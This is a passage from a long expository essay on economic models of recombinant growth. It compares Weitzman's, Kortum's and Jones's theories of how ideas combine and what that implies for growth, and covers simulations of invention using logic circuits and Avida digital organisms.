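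The growth rate follows from a short calculation. Output depends on capital K and ideas A through a function Y = F(K, A), and doubling both inputs doubles output. People invest a share s_k of output in capital, which never wears out. If everything grows at the same rate g, then capital grows by gK a year, so gK = s_kY. Likewise, gA = sπ′(0)Y. Replacing K and A in the function with s_kY/g and sπ′(0)Y/g gives Y = F(s_k, sπ′(0)) · Y/g, and therefore

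g = F(s_k, sπ′(0))

Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, confirm that their continuous-time version of the model leads to the same long-run formula as Weitzman's.

For a Cobb–Douglas economy, the standard textbook case, F(K, A) = θK^α A^(1−α), where θ is a constant and α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. The growth rate is then

g = θ · s_k^α · (sπ′(0))^(1−α)

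If α is one third, making testing ten times as productive multiplies the long-run growth rate by 10^(2/3), or about 4.6. An economy that grew at 2 percent would grow at 9.3 percent, and would double in seven and a half years rather than 35. Making testing a thousand times as productive would multiply the growth rate by 100.

Growth rises less than ten-fold because capital lags behind ideas. At first, the same budget yields ten times as many ideas, so the stock of ideas grows at 20 percent instead of 2. But capital is still growing at 2 percent, so each idea soon has less capital. Output per idea, and with it the testing budget per idea, falls to a little less than half its original level. By then, the growth of ideas has dropped from 20 percent to 9.3 percent, and capital growth has risen to the same rate.

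Raising the research share s ten-fold has the same effect in the formula, but the share can't exceed 100 percent of output. Suppose an economy spends 3 percent of output on testing and invests 25 percent in capital. It would grow fastest if it spent two thirds of output on testing and one third on capital, leaving nothing for consumption. Even this would raise growth only 8.7-fold. Moving money from other uses therefore can't supply a thousand-fold increase in effort, which would have to come from cheaper testing or a much larger economy.

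### When combining gets harder or easier

The steady growth rate depends on a constant π′(0). Weitzman also considered what happens if combining ideas becomes harder or easier as the stock of ideas grows. According to *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, growth can stop if combining becomes harder and ideas matter enough to production, and it can become infinite if combining becomes easier.

For example, an economy might start with a stock of 100 ideas that initially grows by 2 percent a year, with output and the research budget both proportional to the stock. If the cost of an idea never changes, the stock doubles every 35 years. If the cost doubles whenever the stock doubles, the larger budget buys no more ideas, and the economy keeps adding two a year. The first doubling then takes 50 years, the second 100 and the third 200, so the growth rate falls towards zero. If the cost instead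 halves whenever the stock doubles, the first doubling takes 25 years and the second 12.5, and the stock becomes infinite 50 years from the start.

Ten times the effort makes all three versions run ten times as fast, so the blow-up would come after five years. The extra effort does not change which of the three paths the economy follows. That depends on how the cost of testing responds to the stock of ideas, which we cannot infer from the number of combinations.

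Long-run growth also depends on how much production relies on ideas. If the productivity of testing falls to zero, the growth formula becomes F(s_k, 0). This is zero for a Cobb–Douglas economy, which cannot grow forever by adding machines of a familiar kind. If machines could replace ideas well enough, F(s_k, 0) would be positive and capital alone could sustain growth. If every new idea instead needs a minimum amount of equipment before it adds to output, even free ideas cannot make growth faster than the economy can build that equipment.

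### Choosing how much to spend on research

Weitzman fixed the shares of output that go to research and capital. Tsur and Zemel instead let a planner choose them year by year to give households the best stream of consumption, with less weight on later consumption. The planner pays for testing with a tax and gives the resulting knowledge free to every firm.

The planner chooses between capital and research by comparing how much another dollar spent on each would add to output. If capital would add more, the planner spends nothing on research. If research would add more, the planner at first spends all of the economy's income on it, and people consume by running down capital. Once the two returns are equal, the planner keeps them equal by building up capital and ideas together, a path Tsur and Zemel call the turnpike. On this path, the share of income spent on research becomes constant in the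 long run, so Weitzman's assumption of a constant share reasonably describes an economy that has been growing for a long time.

Long-run growth on the turnpike is

g = (r − ρ)/σ

where r is the long-run return on capital, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and σ, which is at least one, measures how strongly they prefer smooth consumption to rising consumption. In a Cobb–Douglas economy, r is proportional to π′(0)^(1−α), so testing that is ten times as productive again gives a factor of 4.6 when α is one third. But the factor now applies to the return on capital, and growth can rise by more. With r at 5 percent, ρ at 3 percent and σ at one, growth is 2 percent. If r rises to 23.2 percent, growth rises to 20.2 percent, which is ten times as much. People pay for the difference by saving, since consumption falls from 60 percent of income to 13 percent. With σ at two and ρ at 1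 percent, growth also starts at 2 percent but rises only to 11 percent.

The planner's shares don't match real economies well. In the first example, research takes 27 percent of income even before testing improves, twice as much as capital investment. Real economies spend several times as much on buildings and machines as on research. The gap is smaller if research includes education, and Tsur and Zemel say their method also applies to investment in human capital.

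Growth can also fail altogether. If the return on capital does not exceed ρ, nobody wants to save forever, and the economy stagnates. In the first example, this would happen if testing became a little less than half as productive. Even when the return does exceed ρ, Tsur and Zemel find that for any initial stock of ideas there is a threshold of initial capital below which the economy eventually stagnates. Some economies just below the threshold do a burst of research, run down their capital and then stop the research, while others never do any.

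The trap can arise because ideas are expensive when there are few of them. In the continuous-time model, the pairs that each new idea makes possible must on average yield one more idea, or new ideas stop coming. With 1,000 ideas, each new one opens about 1,000 pairs, so only one in 1,000 has to succeed. With 105 ideas, it is nearly one in 105. If the success probability has the invented form used earlier, with its ceiling of 1 percent, an idea costs $111 million when there are 1,000 ideas and $2.3 billion when there are 105. A poor economy would have to save for a long time before research at the higher price paid off, and it may be better off consuming.

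Extra research effort could therefore have a larger effect near the threshold than the growth formula implies. A temporary grant of capital could move a stagnating economy onto the turnpike permanently, whereas the same grant to an economy already on it would only help it reach each later level of output sooner. This result depends on the economy being isolated and having to pay for every idea itself, but most poor countries can copy ideas from elsewhere.

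Giving knowledge away does not guarantee the right amount of research either. *Endogenous Recombinant Growth and Intellectual Property Rights* (2017) models a government that buys every new patent in a competitive market and immediately releases its contents. The outcome is still inefficient, and a tax or subsidy that corrects the price of patents can improve it. A problem like this is to be expected whenever ideas are components of other ideas, because a new idea also creates seed ideas for everyone else, and its price may not reflect their value.

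### Where inventors still have to wait

The serial constraint in Weitzman's model is a one-period delay between generations. People can't test a hybrid, an idea that joins two others, until the period after both parents exist. In the 100-idea example, period 0 produces ideas of depth one, period 1 can add ideas of depth two, and no idea made by the end of period 5 can be deeper than six. During these periods testers run out of pairs and have to wait for the next generation.

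After the switch, testers never run out of untested pairs. At the end of period 6, with 21 million tests a period, 156 million of that period's pairs are still untested, enough for more than seven further periods of testing even if testers ignored every new idea. The total number of ideas then grows at the same speed whether testers pick shallow pairs or deep ones.

As in the TAP equation, a particular technology still needs at least as many periods as its depth, however large the stock becomes. Someone must also choose the right pair at every stage, which is very unlikely with random testing. In period 7 of the example there are 26 billion untested pairs, so 21 million random tests give each pair less than a one in 1,000 chance of being tested. After that, the pool grows much faster than the number of tests. If the budget stays fixed, a pair that first becomes possible in period 7 has only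 about a one in 700 chance of ever being tested. Knowing which combinations are promising would therefore raise the chance of reaching a particular technology far more than a ten-fold increase in random testing.

The continuous-time version has no such delay, since people can combine a new idea the instant it appears. In Tsur and Zemel's equation, as in Romer's growth model, ten times the effort therefore produces any given stock of ideas in a tenth of the time. Leaving out the delay does no harm in a study of long-run growth, but it matters when estimating the speed-up, because the delay limits how much extra effort can help.

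### A constant share of good ideas

Steady growth requires the share of viable combinations to stay constant, and there is no obvious reason why it should. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* points out that ideas built from many older ideas may be harder to combine. It also mentions that people may instead invent tools, such as artificial intelligence, that help them find the viable combinations. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl have modelled this possibility.

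The assumption is strong because it implies that an idea gains good partners in proportion to the total number of ideas. If 1 percent of pairs are viable, an idea has about one good partner when there are 100 ideas and about 10,000 when there are a million. It may be more natural to suppose that each idea has a limited number of good partners, however many other ideas exist. The viable share would then halve whenever the stock doubled, and the cost of finding an idea by random testing would double, as in the harder case above, where growth fades.

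Evidence on research productivity also counts against a constant cost. In the long run of Weitzman's model, each new idea costs the same amount of output, while output per worker grows with the stock of ideas. New ideas therefore take less and less labor, and every doubling of the stock takes the same number of researcher-years. The economy-wide estimate in Jones's article on Romer implies that each doubling of knowledge takes eight times as much research as the one before. The comparison is not exact, because Jones measures knowledge by productivity, and the number of ideas could double without productivity doubling. But output in Weitzman's model depends on the number of ideas, so the discrepancy is hard to dismiss as a matter of definition.

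Population causes a related problem. In Tsur and Zemel's version of the formula, the number of workers L multiplies π′(0), so doubling the workforce would raise long-run growth by 59 percent in the Cobb–Douglas case with α at one third. A growing population would make growth accelerate without end, which is what Weitzman set out to explain away. Tsur and Zemel avoid this by holding the labour force constant, which Privileggi calls the strong assumption in their model.

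Weitzman also assumes that the stock of ideas never shrinks, unlike the stock in the TAP equation with losses. This assumption has better support. Jones cites patent research by Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas, who found that more than 80 percent of the technologies ever developed still go into new patents. Patents leave out most of what people have forgotten, but old components seem to remain useful over the period that patents cover.

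### A combinatorial model without combinatorics

Jones instead complains that the combinatorics plays "essentially no formal role" in determining Weitzman's growth rate. He finds this disappointing and puzzling in a model meant to show how ideas build on one another.

He is right about the long run, because the formula for g contains neither H nor the number of ideas in each combination. If inventors in the 100-idea example joined three ideas at a time and 1 percent of triples were viable, the first period would yield 1,617 new ideas, and the second would start with more than 800 million untested triples. Testing would become the bottleneck in period 1 instead of period 6. From then on, 21 million tests would yield 210,000 ideas a period, the same as with pairs.

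This helps somewhat in estimating how fast research could go, because the long-run growth rate does not depend on the number of possible combinations, which nobody can measure. People can at least observe the cost of turning a possibility into a working technology. But steady growth is not evidence for recombination, since any model in which ideas have a constant cost and people reinvest a constant share of output would produce the same curve.

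The model also ignores differences in quality between ideas. A viable idea adds one to the stock whether it is a slightly better candle or the electric light, so once testers have enough to do, having more combinations to choose from has no value. If ideas differ in quality, more combinations can still help people find better ones, which is how Jones makes combinatorics matter again.

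## Letting ideas differ in quality: Kortum and Jones

If ideas differ in quality, progress in lighting or any other activity depends on the best idea found so far, and more research helps only when it finds a better one. Kortum (1997) built a growth model on this principle in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, and Jones later added Weitzman's combinations to it. In both models, the productivity of each new idea is a random draw from a fixed distribution, and producers use only the highest draw.

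Improvements can become rare quickly as technology gets better. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives an example in which the productivities of new ideas follow a bell curve centred on zero. Half of all new ideas beat a technology with a productivity of 0, about one in six beat a technology at 1, and fewer than one in three million beat a technology at 5.

### The chance of a new record

After K draws, the chance that the next one is the best so far is about 1/K, whatever the shape of the distribution. This is because each of the K + 1 draws is equally likely to be the highest, so the newest has a chance of 1/(K + 1). Jones compares this to temperature records in Palo Alto. After K days of measurements in a stable climate, today has about a 1/K chance of being the hottest.

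His theorem is a little more precise. If Z is the best of K draws and F̄(Z) is the chance that a new draw exceeds it, then as K grows, K × F̄(Z) approaches a random number with an average of one. In about one search in 20, this number is above three, because the searchers have been unlucky and their record is easy to beat. In about another one in 20, it is below 0.05, and the searchers face a very long wait for a better draw.

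Kortum (1994), in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, used the same reasoning to count patents, assuming that an inventor gets a patent only for an idea that beats the current best. The first idea always qualifies, the second has a 1/2 chance, the third 1/3, and so on. The expected number of patents after K ideas is the sum of these fractions, roughly ln K + 0.58. A million ideas therefore give about 14 patents, and a billion give about 21.

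### How much better the record gets

The size of the improvements does depend on the upper tail of the distribution. In a Pareto distribution, the chance that a draw exceeds x is x^(−β). If β is 3, ideas that are twice as good are always eight times as rare. In an exponential distribution the chance is e^(−x), so each extra unit of quality makes an idea 2.7 times as rare. A distribution has a thin tail if very good ideas become rare at least as fast as they do in the exponential, which is therefore the borderline case.

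The table shows the quality level that only one draw in a million, or one in a billion, exceeds. This is a reasonable estimate of the best quality found in a million or a billion draws. The units are arbitrary, so only the ratios can be compared between rows.

| Distribution | Best of a million | Best of a billion | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, β = 3 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Lognormal | 116 | 403 | 3.5 |
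| Exponential | 13.8 | 20.7 | 1.5 |
| Normal | 4.75 | 6.00 | 1.26 |
| Gompertz | 2.70 | 3.08 | 1.14 |

(A lognormal variable is one whose logarithm follows a bell curve. Demographers use the Gompertz distribution to model lifespans.)

Drawing a thousand times as many ideas therefore makes the best one ten times as good in the first row and 14 percent better in the last. With a Pareto tail, the average improvement is a fixed percentage of the old record. *Innovation as a search process*, a teaching note on Kortum's model, derives this percentage as 1/(β − 1), or 50 percent when β is 3. With the exponential tail used here, the average improvement is always one unit, which is 7 percent of a record of 13.8 and 5 percent of a record of 20.7.

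### Steady growth from a Pareto tail

Kortum wanted to explain why American research employment had risen sharply over four decades while the number of patents per year and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant. Suppose each researcher has a fixed number of ideas a year and the number of researchers grows exponentially. The total number of ideas, K, eventually grows at the same rate, g_K. The number of patents per year is the number of new ideas times the chance that each is a record. The number of new ideas rises at the rate g_K and the chance of a record falls at that rate, so patenting stays constant.

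For productivity to grow steadily as well, each patent must be worth the same percentage improvement on average. Kortum asks which distributions make the size of a percentage improvement independent of the current record. They have to satisfy F̄(xy) = F̄(x) × F̄(y), and among continuous distributions only the Pareto does. The best of K draws then rises in proportion to K^(1/β), and productivity grows at the rate

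g = g_K/β

If β is 3 and the stock of ideas grows by 6 percent a year, productivity grows by 2 percent a year. Each researcher's chance of a patent keeps falling, but people keep paying for research because a growing population makes each patent more valuable. In the 1994 version, if the population stops growing, the economy ends up with no researchers and no growth.

A β of 3 also fits the economy-wide estimate that each doubling of knowledge takes eight times as much research as the one before. But the statistical estimates that Kortum cites imply a β above 10. At 10, a thousand times as much accumulated research would only double productivity, whereas at 3 it would raise productivity tenfold. Industrial research would account for only 10 to 20 percent of observed productivity growth at the higher value, but nearly all of it at the lower one.

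### Steady growth from combinations

Jones is uneasy about assuming a Pareto tail, since economists usually try to explain the Pareto distributions they find in incomes or city sizes. He also notes that Kortum's model has no combinations. His own model includes them by making K the number of recipes possible from N components, which is 2^N. Twenty components make about a million recipes and 30 make about a billion.

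With an exponential tail, the quality of the best recipe is proportional to ln K, which is 0.69 × N. Going from 20 components to 30 therefore makes the best recipe 1.5 times as good, as in the table. Going from 20 to 200 makes it ten times as good, although the number of recipes rises to about 10⁶⁰. If N grows at the rate g_N, so does productivity.

A Weibull distribution, whose tail is e^(−x^β), covers thinner tails as well. The quality of the best recipe is then proportional to N^(1/β), so productivity grows at g_N/β. This β has a different meaning from Kortum's, but in both models a higher value means good ideas are rarer. The normal distribution behaves like a Weibull with β = 2, so productivity grows half as fast as the number of components.

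Jones's model still needs a distribution whose tail is roughly the right thickness. If N grows exponentially, a lognormal distribution makes the growth rate of productivity rise forever, and a Pareto tail is more explosive still. With a Gompertz tail, productivity rises linearly, so its growth rate falls toward zero. The distributions that produce steady exponential growth include the normal, exponential, gamma and logistic. These are common in statistics textbooks, but that is not evidence that technologies follow them.

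### What a jump in the number of researchers does

In Jones's full model, researchers add components to the stock and learn how good all the resulting recipes are. The number of components they add in a year is

a · R^λ · N^φ

R is the number of researchers and a is a constant. If λ is below one, researchers partly duplicate one another's work, so doubling their number less than doubles their output. Past discoveries make new ones easier if φ is positive, and harder if it is negative because the easiest have already been made.

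Dividing by N gives the growth rate of N, a · R^λ/N^(1−φ). This rate can stay constant only if the numerator and denominator grow equally fast. In the long run, N therefore grows at λ/(1 − φ) times the growth rate of the number of researchers, which follows population growth. The long-run rate does not depend on the number of researchers itself, so a one-off increase in that number raises growth only temporarily, though it raises the level of productivity permanently.

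The temporary effect can last for generations. In an example with λ = 1 and φ = 0, the number of researchers grows by 1 percent a year, apart from one sudden ten-fold jump. The jump raises the growth rate of N from 1 percent to 10 percent. The rate falls to 5.4 percent after a decade and to 1.5 percent after a century, by which time N is almost seven times what it would have been without the jump. Eventually it is ten times as large.

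With ten times as many researchers, the first doubling of N takes 9.5 years instead of 69, which is about seven times as fast. A hundred-fold increase takes 239 years instead of 461, which is less than twice as fast. Population growth alone would have supplied ten times as many researchers after 230 years, so the jump cannot bring any date forward by more than that. If the number of researchers were constant in both cases, ten times as many would reach any level of N in a tenth of the time.

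Kortum's and Jones's models predict the same long-run productivity once both are fitted to the same history. If the number of researchers has grown by 6 percent a year and productivity by 2 percent, then productivity in either model is proportional to the cube root of the number of researchers. Ten times as many researchers eventually make productivity 2.2 times as high, and a thousand times as many make it ten times as high. The dispute about tails hardly matters for this calculation, provided Jones is right about how easily researchers can evaluate recipes.

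Growth would behave differently if the distribution of ideas improved as technology advanced. *Innovation as a search process* includes a version in which researchers learn from the current best technology and no longer waste time on ideas far below it. The quality of the worst idea they consider is always a fixed fraction of the quality of the best one in use. A constant number of researchers then produces constant growth, and ten times as many researchers permanently produce ten times the growth rate. The historical record contradicts this, as it does Romer's 1990 model.

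Jones shows that a fixed distribution could also give this result, but only with an extraordinarily thick tail. In his example, the best of a million draws would typically be a number with more than 400,000 digits. He rejects such a distribution as unrealistic, partly because it implies far more inequality between firms than there is.

### Is the flow of valuable ideas rising?

Growth requires a constant number of record-breaking ideas per year in Kortum's model and a rising number in Jones's. The number must rise in Jones's model because, with a thin tail, each record is a smaller percentage improvement than the one before. It rises because more researchers add more components a year, and each new component doubles the number of recipes, which adds 0.69 records on average (the natural logarithm of 2).

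Kortum could cite the roughly 40,000 patents that American inventors received in each of the years 1915, 1950 and 1985. Jones, with later data, finds 186,000 in 2019, or 390,000 including foreign inventors. He calculates that in Kortum's model such a rise would have made the economy grow eight times as fast.

Kortum and Jones disagree partly about whose patents to count. Kortum acknowledges that the American total, counting foreign inventors, was already rising in 1994, but he leaves them out because they did most of their research elsewhere. Domestic patents also showed no trend between 1952 and 1990 in France, Germany or Britain, though they did rise in Japan. Jones replies that a country's growth depends on the ideas it uses, wherever they come from. He is right about growth, but foreign patents may have risen only because foreign firms began to file more of their existing inventions in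 America.

Legal reforms since about 1980 may also have changed what a patent represents. Jones therefore looks at patent classes between 1950 and 1990, and finds that only 8 of 129 shrank, among them leather and railways. The average growth rate, weighted by class, was 3.6 percent a year. He also uses Kelly and colleagues' count of breakthrough patents, which they identified by analysing the text of patents to find those that differed from earlier ones and resembled later ones. That count rose more than twenty-fold over the twentieth century.

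The count climbed until the late 1930s, collapsed during the Second World War, stayed fairly flat from 1950 to 1980 and then rose about eight-fold by 2002. Computers and electronics account for much of the recent increase; without them, the average growth rate since 1950 is 2.0 percent a year instead of 3.9. Academic publications have grown more smoothly, by 3.3 to 4.4 percent a year since 1970, depending on the database. But a publication doesn't have to improve on the best existing technology, so their growth is weak evidence about records.

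On balance the evidence favours a rising flow, though less clearly than the raw patent totals suggest. The simplest version of Jones's model implies a constant number of patents per researcher, but Kortum reports that patents fell relative to research in a broad set of countries and in every American manufacturing industry with data. Jones's model can match a fall with other values of λ and φ.

Thin tails also create a problem that Jones acknowledges. The best and second-best ideas differ by a roughly constant amount, so the percentage difference between them shrinks as technology improves. Productivity differences between firms should therefore shrink, and so should the markup the owner of the best idea can charge. If markups pay for research, the incentive to do research disappears. Kortum's Pareto tail keeps productivity differences and markups stable, whereas Jones needs another explanation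 for them.

### Who evaluates all the recipes?

The most serious weakness of Jones's model is that it assumes evaluating a recipe takes no research effort. Researchers put effort only into adding a component, and they then learn the quality of every recipe that contains it.

*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* points out that growth would slow if every evaluation used real resources, as it does in Weitzman's model. For example, if the number of components grows 2 percent a year, from 20 to 40 over 35 years, the number of recipes rises a million-fold. Researchers would have to increase their testing by almost 50 percent every year to keep up, and the next doubling of components would require a trillion-fold increase.

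An exponential tail sharply reduces the value of extra effort. Suppose that people have tested a million recipes and now test a million more each year. Making the best recipe twice as good takes about a trillion tests, or a million years. Ten times the effort reduces this to 100,000 years and a thousand times the effort to 1,000 years. The wait shrinks in proportion to effort but is still longer than a human lifetime. If testing instead grew by 4 percent a year, productivity would grow by about 0.3 percent a year at first and half as fast once productivity had doubled.

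Jones replies that the model's prediction of a rising flow of valuable ideas fits the data. He also argues that people can dismiss most bad recipes immediately, so only the good ones take time. Chess grandmasters often find the best move among an enormous number of lines, and the mathematician Henri Poincaré wrote that useless combinations do not even enter an inventor's mind. In the simplest version of the model, the number of record-breaking recipes per researcher is constant, so each researcher would have a manageable amount of serious work. Jones adds that research teams have grown, perhaps because evaluating the best recipes takes more people.

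The chess comparison conflicts with another assumption of the model. A grandmaster can dismiss a move because similar moves have failed before. In Jones's model the quality of each recipe is an independent draw, so no number of failures would help researchers decide which recipes to skip, even when a recipe differs from a failed one by a single component.

Quick sorting becomes possible if similar recipes have similar quality. In the extreme case, each of 20 components raises or lowers productivity by a fixed amount regardless of the others. About 20 tests, one for each component, are enough to identify the best of the million recipes, and 200 components need about 200 tests. The best recipe also improves roughly in proportion to N, so growth is steady and the amount of testing stays manageable. Real components fall between this extreme and independent draws, since movable type is of little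 use without an ink that clings to it. Jones leaves correlated draws to future work and expects his results to hold if the correlation fades quickly between recipes. But in that case each test reveals little about other recipes, and the number of tests needed becomes a problem again.

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl take an intermediate position, according to *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*. In their model, researchers become less able to search the possible combinations as the number of combinations increases, and growth slows but never stops.

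Drug research offers some direct evidence. Teng (2025), in *Innovation through Recombination*, broke patented anti-allergy drugs down into functional groups, standard chemical units that govern how a molecule behaves. Of the new drugs from 1990 to 2010, 79 percent combined groups that earlier drugs had already used, and only 13 percent contained a new group. If researchers evaluated every recipe as soon as its components were available, few worthwhile combinations of old groups should have been left. A backlog of untested combinations, as in Weitzman's model, explains the pattern more easily. The evidence covers only one small market, though, and Jones's components could include laboratory techniques and whole molecules as well as functional groups.

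### No recipe waits for another

Because the draws in Kortum's model are independent, no idea has to come before another, and researchers could in principle make all the draws at once. Jones argues that his model allows for order implicitly, since new ideas can become components of later ones, and nobody could have invented the smartphone before the telephone and the semiconductor. But his equation for N contains only the number of components, not which ones they are or how long each takes to develop, so a smartphone and a better candle are equally available as the next draw.

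More researchers therefore always help, and no step has a minimum time. With λ at 1, a thousand teams would finish the 14 team-years of work on the town's printing press in five days. With λ at 0.5, a thousand times as many teams do only 32 times as much work, and the press takes about five months. Both times are far shorter than the three years the press needs if each discovery takes at least a year.

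## Simulating prerequisites: logic circuits, digital organisms and recipe books

Many counting models, like Jones's, depend only on how many components or technologies exist, not on which ones. Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014) make this simplification openly in *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*. In their simplest model, any two inventions are equally likely to combine. Growth is then hyperbolic, and a single equation can describe it.

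A single equation is not enough when particular technologies have particular prerequisites. Suppose two towns both start with metalworking, ink, paper and the wine press, and each adds one technology. The first develops type metal and can go on to develop movable type, while the second develops oily ink and cannot yet do so. Both have five technologies, so a formula based on that number would predict the same future for both. The modeller has to track which technologies exist, and 100 technologies can form up to 2¹⁰⁰ different sets. Instead of solving equations for so many cases, researchers repeatedly simulate small artificial worlds and count what appears.

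### From one gate to an adder

Arthur and Polak (2004), in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, modeled technologies as logic circuits, whose inputs and outputs are either 0 or 1. A truth table lists a circuit's outputs for every possible set of inputs, so a computer can check what a new circuit does. Most runs start with one component, the NAND gate, which returns 0 when both its inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. NAND gates alone are enough to build any logic circuit.

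Arthur and Polak gave the program a list of 87 needs, each with its own truth table. The simplest is NOT, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. The hardest include adding two eight-digit binary numbers. At each step, the program picks up to 12 components at random, wires them together at random and tests the resulting circuits. It keeps a circuit that comes closer to meeting some need than any existing circuit, or that does the same job as an existing one at a lower cost, which depends on the number of parts. Later steps can then pick the new circuit as a single component.

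The program therefore keeps some circuits that don't work yet. In one run, a circuit named TECH-712 correctly computed the two higher digits of a sum of two-bit numbers but got the lowest digit wrong. A later step added parts that corrected the error.

Within 250,000 steps, the program produced a 4-bit adder, an eight-input AND gate and a circuit that tests whether two 4-bit numbers are equal, though not all in the same run. Inventions came in clusters. After the OR gate appeared, versions with three, four and five inputs soon followed.

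Progress depended heavily on the list of needs. With the general list, some runs took more than 675,000 steps to find even a 4-bit adder. When Arthur and Polak cut the list to 13 needs that help in building adders, the program found an 8-bit adder within 64,000 steps, but it produced a much narrower range of circuits.

An 8-bit adder has 16 inputs and nine outputs. The inputs have 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible combinations, and for each one every output can be 0 or 1, so there are 2 to the power of 9 × 65,536 possible functions, which is more than 10 to the power of 177,554. Blind search would have had no realistic chance of finding the adder among them. This comparison somewhat overstates the program's achievement, because most of those functions follow no pattern, whereas an adder repeats the same small operation for each digit. When Arthur and Polak used random truth tables as the difficult needs,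 the program often failed to meet them. It works well when complicated things are repetitions of simpler ones, and microchips fit that description better than drugs do.

### Taking away a stepping stone

A full adder adds two bits and a carry from the previous column. When Arthur and Polak removed it from the shorter list of needs, the program did not find even a 2-bit adder in a million steps. With the full adder on the list, it had found an 8-bit adder in less than a fifteenth of that number. The full adder is a stepping stone, an intermediate technology without which a later one is practically never found.

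This is surprising at first, because the list still included the 1-bit adder, which adds two bits without a carry from an earlier column. The program could still have built a 2-bit adder from four parts, three 1-bit adders and an OR gate, compared with two parts when a full adder is available.

By a rough calculation, the two-part route, which joins a 1-bit adder and a full adder, succeeds about once in 4,000 attempts, and the four-part route about once in 90 million. Under the program's wiring rule, each input of a newly attached part stays open with a probability of 0.2 and otherwise connects to a random output of the circuit built so far. Once the right parts have been drawn in the right order, this rule joins the two parts correctly about one time in 21 and the four parts about one time in 8,800. If the program already has the simpler circuits, it draws a particular part one time in 14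 when the full adder is available and one time in 12 when it is not. The last of the four parts is twice as likely to be drawn, because either an OR gate or an XOR gate, which returns 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1, works there. The calculation leaves out partly correct circuits, which should have made the longer route easier, though evidently not by enough.

The need for a full adder can help the program build a 2-bit adder even before it has built a full adder. Arthur and Polak report that this occasionally happened, because circuits the program had kept as partial progress towards a full adder were also useful in the 2-bit adder. When they replaced the intermediate needs with random truth tables of the same size, the program again did worse, so the intermediate needs have to be related to the final one.

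Arthur and Polak draw a parallel with radar, which nobody could have invented without amplifiers and wave generators. Both existed because people had wanted them for other purposes. Engineers built the amplifier in 1912 from the triode vacuum tube and other circuit parts. It led to the oscillator, which generates pure waves, and then to the mixer, which shifts their frequency. These made radio transmitters and receivers possible, and so radio broadcasting. A government that funded only radar in 1900 might have had the same trouble as the program without its full adder, though human engineers can set themselves intermediate goals.

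### When a better part arrives

When the program finds a better version of a circuit, it immediately replaces the old version in every circuit that used it. If the new version no longer uses a certain part, and nothing else does either, that part becomes obsolete, and its own parts may too. Similarly, carriage makers and blacksmiths lost much of their work when horse transport was replaced. Schumpeter called such episodes gales of destruction.

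The number of circuits in use sometimes fell, although the number ever invented can only rise. Across 20 runs, the sizes of these collapses roughly followed a power law, with small ones common and large ones rare. Arthur and Polak take this as a sign that the system resembles a sandpile, in which one more grain can set off a slide of any size. The evidence is thin because too few circuits were ever in use for very large collapses to occur.

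Obsolescence has a harsher effect in some counting models than in Arthur and Polak's simulation. In one version by Solé and colleagues, the chance that inventors reuse an invention falls exponentially as newer ones accumulate. Growth starts out hyperbolic but ends up linear, because the number of recent inventions available for combining becomes roughly constant in the long run. In Arthur and Polak's simulation, a better part takes over the uses of the old one, so the program can build at least as much as before. Replacement there also takes no time or effort, whereas a real manufacturer may need years to redesign a product around a better component.

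### Programs that copy themselves

The full-adder result matches an earlier experiment on evolution. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues studied digital organisms, short computer programs that copy themselves and compete for the processor time they need to run. Their software, Avida, occasionally makes copying errors, so offspring can differ from their parents.

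Each population began with 3,600 copies of an ancestor that could do nothing but reproduce. The ancestor had 50 instructions, drawn from 26 available kinds. Each newborn replaced a nearby organism, so the population size stayed constant. A run lasted almost 16,000 generations at the ancestor's pace of reproduction.

An organism ran faster, and could therefore reproduce faster, if it performed logic functions on 32-bit strings. Only one of the 26 instructions, NAND, was a logic operation, so organisms had to build every other function from it. The reward doubled with each additional NAND operation a function needed.

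| Function | NAND operations needed | Speed multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| NOT, NAND | 1 | 2 |
| AND, OR-NOT | 2 | 4 |
| OR, AND-NOT | 3 | 8 |
| NOR, XOR | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | 5 | 32 |

EQU, the hardest of the nine functions, returns 1 wherever the two strings have the same digit and 0 elsewhere. An organism gets each reward once, and the rewards multiply, so one that performs all nine functions runs about 34 million (2²⁵) times as fast as one that performs none.

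Lenski and colleagues then varied which functions earned a reward.

| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row tested more genomes than those in the first, an average of 21.5 million different ones compared with 12.2 million, because their genomes stayed smaller and they reproduced faster. EQU could still evolve when only EQU is rewarded, since zero out of 50 runs is statistically compatible with a chance of up to about 6 percent per run. But even at 6 percent, EQU would take about ten times as long to appear, on average, as it did with all the rewards.

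In one population, the first organism to perform EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions to do so, and 22 of those 35 were also needed for simpler functions. A single mutation completed EQU, but nearly all the other parts were already in place because they had been useful for something else.

### Many routes, one paymaster

No particular simpler function was essential. Lenski and colleagues tried all 36 ways of withholding the reward for one or two of them, and in every case at least one of the ten populations evolved EQU. In the 23 populations that evolved EQU when all the functions were rewarded, the parent of the first organism to perform it performed between four and eight of the simpler functions, but each of the eight was missing from at least one of these parents.

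These populations needed several stepping stones, but no specific one was essential. Someone who studied only one population's history would probably list too many prerequisites, as would a historian who treated every ancestor of the printing press as indispensable. Similarly, in some of Arthur and Polak's runs, the program produced the slightly more complicated implication gate before NOT and used it in many circuits until simpler parts became available.

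In both experiments the researchers decided what counted as useful. Lenski and colleagues anticipate the complaint that they biased the outcome by rewarding functions on which EQU could build. They reply that evolutionary theory requires this, since it holds that complex features arise by modifying simpler ones that were already useful. That reply is adequate for their purpose of showing that such a route is possible, but economists cannot infer from it how often real intermediate technologies pay for themselves.

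The size of the rewards also matters. Nelson and Sanford (2011) lowered them in *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms* and found that no new logic functions evolved when a function raised fitness by about 7.5 percent or less. At about 20 percent, only half the functions evolved. Sanford is a critic of the standard account of evolution, but the finding is a reason for caution about Avida, whose usual rewards at least double an organism's speed. Human inventors are probably less sensitive to the size of the reward, because an engineer can deliberately keep a design that is 5 percent better, whereas a slightly faster organism can easily be lost by chance.

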